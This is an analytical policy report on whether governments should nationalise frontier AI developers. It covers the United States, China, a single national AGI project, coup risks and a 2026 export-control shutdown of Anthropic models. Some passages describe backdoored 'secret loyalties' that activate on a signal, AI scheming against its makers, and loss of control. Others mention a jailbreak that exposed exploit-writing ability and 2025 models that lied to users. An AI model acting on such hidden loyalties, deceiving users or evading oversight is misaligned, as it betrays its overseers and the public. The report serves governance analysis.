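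In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim sets out two designs that separate money from control almost completely. One gives citizens non-voting shares, which would pay them part of the profits but give them no say in decisions. The other gives the government a "golden share", which carries a veto when public safety is at risk. The US government already has a golden share in US Steel, which it obtained in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in OpenAI with a veto over releases would be a stronger form of nationalisation than the 5 per cent stake that OpenAI offered in July, even though the government would own almost none of the company.

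The Intel stake shows that ownership can have little effect. The government paid $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded, and can buy a further 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. That option may discourage a sale, but it doesn't let officials choose which chips Intel makes or who buys them. The president has plenty of informal influence over Intel because it depends on federal support, but he had much of that influence before the government owned any shares.

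### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works and report to an independent committee of the company's board.

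The government doesn't appoint the auditor or specify how to test, and the reports go to the board. The accord therefore doesn't give the government even visibility unless companies choose to share what their auditors find.

Implementation was slow but had begun by December. Officials met the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) and announced some deadlines, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. The White House statement included no penalty for missing either deadline.

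President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it. The force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*). Planning and consultation don't take any decisions away from developers, but they could later help the government act faster in a crisis, because it would already have a plan and an official responsible for it.

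### State steering in China

The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering", rather than "nationalisation", for Beijing's influence over its AI companies. It describes the common assumption that Beijing could nationalise these companies overnight as partly true but mostly misleading. The Chinese government already has so many ways to influence a private company that it would gain relatively little by owning one.

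Registration gives the Chinese government some control over the release of AI services. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is conditional permission, and the United States has no equivalent. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they largely don't restrict training or internal use.

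A state can gain some influence over training by supplying compute. According to the Cairo Review, the commission that supervises China's central state-owned enterprises is pushing them to invest more in computing capacity and to work with AI companies. China's current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, and a national system to monitor and dispatch compute. A developer that relies on a state-owned data centre has good reason to follow official priorities, but it can escape some of this pressure by renting chips abroad, as Chinese companies have done in Malaysia.

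State-owned partners are also large customers, and can require by contract that a model meet state standards or run on domestic chips.

Chinese law provides for Communist Party organisations in private firms, and officials can give a company informal guidance that it would be unwise to ignore. The state sometimes also takes a very small shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. For its size, that stake gives a government much more control than the Intel stake does.

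Seizing a laboratory could also damage it. Chinese developers compete for scarce engineers, depend on commercial customers and take part in open-source research. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best people and spend its time reporting to officials, however much compute the state gave it. The Cairo Review finds signs that the Chinese government understands this risk, citing policy documents that stress pay, mobility between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. China also passed a law in 2025 to promote the private economy.

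Official support for private business is not very strong evidence by itself, because Beijing has professed it for decades, including while it was punishing companies. How it punished them is more informative. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Beijing got the obedience it wanted without having to run the company. Alibaba remained private and went on to build the Qwen models.

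China's model companies may be less integrated with the armed forces than their American rivals. The Cairo Review reports no evidence of deep involvement, whereas Anthropic has reportedly placed engineers inside the NSA. But the Chinese military is secretive, so such involvement could be hidden, and American officials have accused DeepSeek of supporting it. If the Cairo Review is right, the Chinese state has more control over the release of models while the American state makes more use of its companies' models for intelligence and military work, so neither country has simply nationalised AI further than the other.

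### What might lead to seizure

The Cairo Review lists conditions that could push each government towards harder control. These are one analyst's forecasts, and no government has announced that it would act on them. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn hints at such control by mentioning "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning.

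One trigger for nationalisation in the United States is a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, especially if its own developer admits that it is unsafe to release generally. Something close to this happened in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its cyber capabilities. By late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, according to the article that Ya Libnan reposted, and Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack recent encryption standards. The White House replied that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" and continued with the voluntary accord. A dangerous capability is evidently not enough by itself to trigger nationalisation, at least while the damage is still hypothetical.

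Military dependence is another proposed trigger for nationalisation, on the theory that a state will demand the right to override any system it uses to fight. The Anthropic case supports the claim about override rights but casts doubt on the idea that dependence leads to seizure. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies sold comparable models. It would have a stronger motive to take over a laboratory that was far ahead of everyone else, but frontier developers have rarely held such a lead for long.

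The government might also react if it lost track of AI development, for instance by learning of a major training run too late to assess it. This is a real possibility when developers submit their models voluntarily. The remaining American trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that China's armed forces were using frontier models in a way that threatened the American lead.

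The Chinese list has five conditions:

- a laboratory becomes strategically indispensable and resists official guidance;
- a model contributes to a serious cyber, biological or political incident;
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute;
- the United States or its allies cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private companies with different incentives;
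- companies move so much of their computing abroad, or take so much foreign capital, that the state loses control of the compute.

Even then, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions, and to take formal ownership only if these fail. This prediction seems right for a company that can be frightened into compliance, but less convincing for a wartime emergency, when a government may want to merge several laboratories and assign their staff and chips to one task. That is awkward to do through separate private companies.

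Schneier and Sanders suggest a less dramatic route. According to InternetUA's summary of their essay, they argue that the United States should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies prove financially unviable in the market, because the laboratories would still be valuable to society. They don't predict that the government will do this, but it would remove the largest practical obstacle to eminent domain, since a bankrupt company's shareholders can't expect a trillion dollars in compensation.

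## One government project or several private ones

If the US government took over the leading AI developers, it could keep OpenAI and Anthropic as two competing public laboratories. Or it could merge them, along with everyone else's chips and staff, into a national project, meaning a single government-led effort that does most of the country's frontier AI development. Most arguments for public control concern who owns AI, but the most worrying arguments against it concern the effects of having only one project, whoever owns it.

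### The case for public control

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" that the people must win. One of his main pieces of evidence is a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. He takes this to mean that Anthropic would permit a model to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't legalise smaller harms, and victims can still sue for those. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk.

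Ackerman is more persuasive about how little the public knows. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Many people suspect that such forecasts are meant to inflate share prices before the companies go public. Ackerman points out that people outside the laboratories can't tell whether the forecasts are sincere. But a government could find out by requiring disclosure and sending in inspectors. His argument from secrecy to nationalisation therefore also depends on the companies being too powerful to regulate.

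He had made that argument around Thanksgiving 2025 in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. He wrote that only the state has power to match that of the industry's owners. His plan is to wait for a crash, when the companies will ask for a rescue and say that national security depends on them. The government can then use the same claim to pay them almost nothing or put them into receivership. He would like Congress to restore the president's power to requisition property, a part of the Defense Production Act that Congress let lapse in 1953. He would also consider adding justices to the Supreme Court to get past its 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

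Most of these steps make the presidency stronger. Ackerman quotes Senator Phil Gramm's description of the Act as "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", and hopes the government will use it as Gramm feared. But a later president whom Ackerman detests would inherit the same powers. His plan would move AI from a few billionaires to government officials, but he does not explain how voters would control those officials.

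In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the failed companies into public agencies and splitting them in two. The part that develops models would work like a national laboratory, under the same congressional oversight as the $200 billion the government already spends on research and development. The part that runs the data centres would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners. The agencies would train only on properly licensed data and take no money from advertisers. They would also end the "perpetually dueling training runs" on which companies spend heavily to outdo each other. Schneier and Sanders cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents, though none has produced a frontier model.

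Also on the left, Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because companies built it out of humanity's collective work, and that any bailout should come with public ownership. Peter Dorman, in *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), also in Jacobin, is warier of a single public owner. He proposes purpose trusts, which hold a company in order to serve a stated aim and treat profit as secondary. Different trusts could pursue different aims, so public-minded ownership would not require everyone to agree on what AI is for.

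Some people who want a government project don't object to the companies. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* recounts that in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to bring the laboratories and the big cloud providers into a voluntary consortium for national security reasons. On this view, if private companies can't protect model weights from a determined foreign state, someone with better defences should hold them.

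Sam Altman's remark about making AGI a government project is more ambiguous. The journalist Casey Newton, whom Futurism quotes, thinks Altman doesn't want the government to nationalise AI companies, at least for now.

### The case against it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute describes markets as a way to discover which ideas work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, and officials picking winners then would probably have picked others. He expects publicly owned firms to spend their effort on pleasing politicians.

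His best evidence on this comes from Alfred Kahn, an economist who studied regulated industries. Kahn observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies, because it relies on them to provide the service. President Carter later put him in charge of the board that set American airline routes and fares. Kahn found the board so captured by the airlines that he helped abolish it. Such capture is also a problem for licensing, and so for some of the alternatives to nationalisation.

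Thierer also fears political control of AI models' answers. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its special share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change a model's answers. Thierer compares this to Brendan Carr, head of the Federal Communications Commission, threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

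Private ownership didn't protect those broadcasters from pressure, but it can let a company refuse and accept the consequences, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The head of a nationalised laboratory who refused could expect to be replaced within days.

Staffing is a more practical difficulty. Lockwood ridicules the idea that a government could hire "affordable mission-driven staff" for frontier work, given what Meta and OpenAI pay (*A critique of the call for public AI*, 2024). Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. That might work after a crash, when few private employers could offer more, but many employees would leave during a boom.

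Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, warn that public part-ownership of AI companies entangles the public interest with corporate profit, though they don't reject it outright. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever its own regulators lowered the share price. Schneier and Sanders suspect that companies willing to give up stock expect to get more back through favourable policy. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) makes the libertarian objection that a company doesn't owe the state anything for using other people's books and inventions. It adds that Facebook looked like a permanent public utility until teenagers lost interest in it.

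### Would one project race less?

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leader. It compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. Davidson and Hadshar call AGI development "centralised" when only one project does pre-training, the text-prediction phase of training.

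Companies that fear losing to a competitor have a reason to skimp on safety, and a merger removes the competitor. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside a single project can race each other and regulation can slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also has some good effects, since companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible. They conclude that one project would reduce racing at home, but maybe not by a lot.

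The pressure to race China depends mostly on the size of the American lead, and speeding up now can make it easier to slow down later. Suppose the United States would build a dangerously capable system in 24 months and China in 30. American developers could then spend up to six months testing and fixing their system before China caught up. If they pooled their chips and finished in 18 months, they could spend up to twelve. China would catch up in month 30 either way, but the developers would have more time to work on the dangerous system itself, which is when safety work is likely to be most useful.

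The numbers are illustrative, and a small change reverses the result. If China responds with its own merger and finishes in 22 months, the lead falls to four months and the American merger has made things worse. The reasoning also assumes, as formal models of international racing often do, that the winner takes nearly everything and that governments act rationally. It further requires governments to know how far ahead they are.

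The lead could also disappear if a large government project became bureaucratic, or if China blockaded Taiwan to cut off the project's chips. A government that created the project to win a race may also find it politically hard to use its lead for safety. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" explicitly to race to AGI. It seems unlikely that the director of such a programme would ask Congress to let it pause for a year. Davidson and Hadshar call the overall effect on racing with China unclear, but their best guess is that racing would intensify.

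Readers who replied to them disagreed about whether merging projects speeds up research. One pointed to nuclear fusion, where a single faction won most government funding for about half a century with a plan to build ever larger machines of one design, the tokamak. This reader thought the plan crowded out better designs and progress became very slow. Another answered that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and computers, and that funding became centralised because the problem was hard. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the question, since it mostly created a new effort rather than merging existing ones.

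Whether a slowdown counts against a national project depends on which risks one worries about. Thierer considers lost innovation the main drawback. One reader saw the slowdown as the main attraction, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. One author called this position reasonable but did not favour using bureaucracy to slow the project, since it would also make the project less competent at safety.

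### Would it be harder to rob?

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them and access to the government's best defences. It is also a more attractive target, and China might start seriously trying to steal the model weights sooner, before the defences were ready. A single project could give spies more people to recruit, for example if three laboratories with 100 employees each became one project with 1,000. Davidson and Hadshar therefore don't know whether centralising would make theft less likely overall. They think it would do more to keep the weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which is more capable and more motivated.

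One reader thought the risk of theft from several projects had been underestimated, because an attacker needs to succeed against only one. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the attacker has to divide its effort, so its chance against each may fall to 33 per cent. But its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

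The reader made the percentages up, and the calculation treats the three attacks as independent. Companies that use the same cloud provider or software share some weaknesses, which makes the combined risk lower than calculated. The loss also depends on which company is robbed, because last year's model from a lagging company is worth less than the best model in the world. Even so, the reader is probably right that one project would be safer than several, all else being equal.

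One author conceded that a single project would probably be more secure, but thought the better question was whether several could be secure enough. This author expected the US government to be able to bring between two and five projects up to SL4 and maybe SL5, the top levels on a RAND scale. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 most of their highest-priority ones. This expectation is optimistic, because nobody had shown that a commercial laboratory could reach SL5 and still get its work done. Knowing how many sites the government can protect against China would settle the disagreement. The security argument for a single project is very strong if the government can protect only one site, but mostly disappears if it can protect four.

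### Concentrated power against loss of control

Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that a single project would concentrate power more than several would. It would have more resources than any company has now, and no rival to expose its misconduct or undercut its prices. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because the project could keep its best system to itself without losing customers to a competitor. The project would also become closely entangled with the government, because the president can pay far more attention to one project than to six.

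How much a single government project would add to the concentration of power depends on how concentrated the industry would become anyway. Some people think a single project is inevitable because the cost of training will drive everyone else out of business. Davidson and Hadshar disagree, arguing that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The lead in AI kept changing hands in 2025 and 2026, which fits their view so far.

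They think it is "very unclear" overall whether centralising would be good or bad, and that nobody should be very confident that it would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably be net bad, because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they admit that a higher risk could outweigh their worries about power.

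One reader supported this point with an argument about repeated gambles. If each project that builds AGI has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 5 per cent with one project, about 14 per cent with three (1 − 0.95³) and about 23 per cent with five. This would be true even if none of them raced. The reader also thinks that attack is easier than defence, because people are easy to kill and will give up a great deal when their families are threatened. A well-behaved AI built three months before an uncontrolled one might therefore not protect anyone.

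Davidson and Hadshar gave two main answers. The first is that several projects also mean several attempts at a solution, so "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible laboratory could work out how to align very capable systems and share the method. Or it could produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that schemes against its makers, which would frighten every other developer into looking for such scheming. The second is that a misaligned system is more dangerous when it has no equal than when it has to contend with powerful, well-behaved rivals.

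The reader replied that companies had shown little sign of sharing safety methods with commercial value, and that some had no serious safety policy. In 2025 several companies released models that blatantly lied to users, and people used them anyway because they were more capable. One author agreed that this was weak evidence against relying on customers to reward safety, and had also become more worried about racing. The author still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six.

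A small number of projects seems more defensible than either one or many. The gambling argument is strongest against having many developers, because each addition raises the risk while contributing fewer new ideas. Competition matters most in the step from one project to two, because a single project has no rival. The calculation also treats a project's chance of failure as fixed. A national project that cut its own risk to 2 per cent by working slowly would be safer than two careful companies at 5 per cent each, while one that raised its risk to 15 per cent to beat China would be more dangerous than three such companies.

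A government can also reduce the number of gambles without running the only project, by requiring permission for each training run above a certain size, as Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026. The reader thought that rules this strict amount to centralisation under another name. Davidson and Hadshar's definition distinguishes the two, which is important because a licensing authority can block a dangerous model but doesn't have sole possession of the most powerful system in the country.

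### How one project could make a coup easier

People who seize power illegally have always needed helpers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev but failed, partly because a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The central worry in Davidson's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups is that AI could replace the people who might refuse. If AI systems can do the planning, the hacking, the surveillance and eventually the fighting, a leader who commands enough of them needs very few human supporters.

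The simplest route is an AI system that openly obeys whoever is in charge. A president could order a national project to build military systems that follow the president's instructions, legal or not. With private suppliers, several companies would have to agree, and some of their engineers would probably object in public. The president could replace the head of a national project, and classification rules would keep most objections secret.

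A small group could gain power covertly through what Davidson and Hadshar call secret loyalties, which are undetected biases in an AI system towards its developers or some other small group. Someone with access to training could add examples that teach a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal and then help the group, or to give advice that always leans slightly in the group's favour. If engineers later use that model to help build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on.

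A bias built into a model is harder to hide when several companies develop AI, because a rival has the expertise to find it and a commercial reason to publish it. Having several companies also limits the damage, because if the army uses one company's model and the courts use another's, a compromised model doesn't control both. A single project would probably supply both institutions.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if nobody has tampered with the model. A company that kept its best model to itself for a year would lose customers to competitors that released theirs. A single project, with no competitors, could hold back its best system indefinitely and give a few officials a capability that nobody else in the country could match or even assess. The officials could use it to find weaknesses in other institutions' computer systems or to outthink the people meant to oversee them.

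Having several projects also creates a risk of a coup. Each project has a chief executive who might be tempted to attempt one, and the argument about repeated gambles applies to ambitious people as well as to misaligned AI. Davidson and Hadshar also accept that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. The crucial difference is that a company attempting a coup would face a government and several other companies with similar AI, while a president attempting one with a national project would face institutions that probably have nothing comparable.

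The risk that someone uses AI to seize power also overlaps with the risk of losing control of AI. A plotter who replaces soldiers and officials with AI gives it enormous power and removes most of the people who could notice it misbehaving. If the AI is misaligned, the coup may put the AI in power instead of the plotter. So someone who worries mainly about loss of control still has a reason to care who runs a single project. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers had given up on a single project for this reason, expecting President Trump to appoint someone who wouldn't understand or care about the dangers.

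### Whether the safeguards would last

A national project could have rules against all of this. Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting it to pre-training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. It could also publish its risk analyses, and laws could forbid it from buying political advertising or media companies. But Davidson and Hadshar haven't seen a plan that looks anywhere near robust enough, and they ask what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it had become very powerful. A company in a competitive market has to sell access to avoid bankruptcy, whereas a national project would do so because of a policy that the government could change.

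Outside audits look the most fragile. An auditor can find a secret loyalty only by testing the real models with help from people who know how to build them. If there is only one project, most of those people work there. Officials can also classify the auditors' findings or fire the auditors. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the legally required notice. Eight of them sued, and in September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

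Shared access would last somewhat longer, depending on the form it takes. The project could cut companies off from an online service in an afternoon, but it couldn't take back copies of the weights. Davidson and Hadshar propose a similar rule for a leading private developer, which would have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The same rule could apply to a national project. But a project that wanted to break away could stop sharing new models, and if AI were improving quickly, the old copies would lose their value as a check within months. Each copy also gives thieves another target, which undoes some of the security that justified the merger.

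Dividing authority works best when it divides control of something physical. Congress could require two officials to approve each use of the most capable model, but that would do little to check a president who appoints both of them. Schneier and Sanders' plan is more promising, although they designed it for other reasons. If local and regional utilities own the data centres, the laboratory can't run its models at scale without their cooperation. A president could try to override them with priority orders under the Defense Production Act, but the utilities could at least go to court while they still controlled the machines.

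All of these checks work better if someone outside the project can build and run advanced AI. Auditors need that expertise, companies with shared weights need chips to use them, and courts and legislatures need AI advice that doesn't come from the system they are judging. A second laboratory, with its own compute and a model nearly as good, could provide much of this and would have its own reasons to do so. It would also somewhat reduce the security and control over racing that make a single project attractive. It would have to be in place early, since a project already far ahead would have little reason to allow a competitor.

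## National AI programmes outside the United States and China

Most countries have no frontier developer to nationalise. Their banks, hospitals and ministries use the best models through foreign companies' online services, so these countries care less about who owns the companies than about whether access will continue. In June 2026, a US government order cut off their access to two of those models in a single evening.

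A state that can cut others off from a technology gives them a reason to build a substitute, even a worse or more expensive one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, illustrate this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with Washington, because nobody could promise what a future president would do. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI, where they think promises of access may be even less credible because the models belong to companies that also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

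### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking, on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told reporters that officials had tested the model and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald. On 12 June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reversed the approval in a letter to the company.

Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to let any "foreign person" use it, even inside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered a bank in Paris and a French engineer in Anthropic's own offices. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched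 both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used them through the big cloud platforms also lost access, but Anthropic's other models kept working.

The letter didn't describe the security concern in any detail. Press reports said an American company had told officials about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that exposed the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, gave a milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

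Nobody had previously applied export controls to the use of a running model. The controls had long covered chips, and a Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have extended them to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which does not obviously justify cutting off Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw export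 controls, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did little for allies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after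 a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

### How allies reacted

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the shutdown. President Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" but was glad that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, according to SecurityWeek. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products was switched on and off, Newsday (2026) reports. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the leaders and several chief executives discussed letting allies use the most advanced models through "trusted partners".

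Other politicians reacted as one would expect from the history of GPS. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects these reactions and similar ones from Britain and Finland.

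There is a good case that the order wasn't aimed at allies. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* reads it as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. On this view, officials wanted to stop a model they considered dangerous, and the order fell on foreigners because export control was the only power immediately available. This fits with American domestic law, which gave officials no direct way to hold back a release. But a European hospital that loses a model is no better off because the harm was unintended. Being overlooked may even be the greater danger, since an official who considered the harm to an ally might have decided against cutting it off.

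The immediate damage was probably modest. A week into the shutdown, AI Frontiers' commentary *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and still available, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration. It also correctly predicted that the controls would not last, because they barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from the models they were helping to develop.

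The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. The city of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats all three as responses to the order. Sakana's slogan clearly was, but the other two models must already have been nearly finished, because training a model takes more than a few days.

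The same caution applies to government programmes. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the letter. The package targets €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. The order strengthened the case for existing plans. Euronews (2026) reported a few days later that European capitals still disagreed about how much to spend.

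### What governments have built so far

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. The index had one project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, spread over 67 countries. Launches peaked at 51 in the second half of 2025, well before the June directive, and fell to 41 in the first half of 2026. Besides guarding against a cut-off, governments want investment and jobs, AI that handles their languages well, and somewhere to process secret data.

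Most of these programmes are small. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), two-fifths of the countries have a single project, while the ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, with nearly two-thirds of the total coming from the United Arab Emirates and Japan. These totals include money that governments have announced but not yet spent, so they are a better guide to ambition than to results.

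The table compares five programmes, based mostly on Woodward and Rogoyski's survey and the CNAS index. The sums cover different periods and purposes, and some of the British sums may overlap.

| Programme | Money | Compute | Models | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Aims to mobilise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme | Four or five planned "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | The leading developer, France's Mistral, is private and trails the American companies | Imported chips; electricity at about twice the US price |
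| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public compute, £500 million for domestic firms, £1.1 billion for hardware | About 21 exaFLOPS of public AI capacity in early 2026, up from 2 a year earlier | An open-weight national model, due in late 2026 | American chips and frontier models |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, approved in 2024 | Several public clusters, plus a supercomputer that the UAE is financing | Sarvam and Param2, for Indian languages | Foreign chips and capital |
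| United Arab Emirates | Reportedly $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | A planned five-gigawatt campus; over 4,000 Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud | The open-weight Falcon family | American chips and export conditions; limits on work with China |
| South Korea | Undisclosed for its largest listed model | Up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for that model | A.X K1, open-weight and trained from scratch | American chips |

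Spending is only loosely related to the models produced. South Korea's A.X K1 came from a consortium led by SK Telecom, which bought its own chips and spent about 73 days on the main training run. The model has 519 billion weights but uses 33 billion of them for each token. Training on ten trillion tokens would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. That is roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and perhaps a thirtieth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. A mid-sized rich country can evidently train a large model by itself, though one well short of the frontier.

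The four or five gigafactories in the European plan would together hold 400,000 to 500,000 chips. A single American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the open-weight model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. But a project without a foreign partner can still run on foreign chips, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any compute project outside China being wholly independent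 of American technology in the near term.

### Running a model and training one

Woodward and Rogoyski divide sovereignty into parts that most states can afford and one that almost none can. The affordable parts include inference, which means running a finished model. For tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can build a data centre it controls and use it to run open-weight or licensed models for its ministries, power grid and hospitals. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more. Control over data is mostly a matter of law, since a government can decide which records may leave the country and give itself the right to audit any system that uses them. The government also needs people who can test and operate the models, which costs tens of millions a year.

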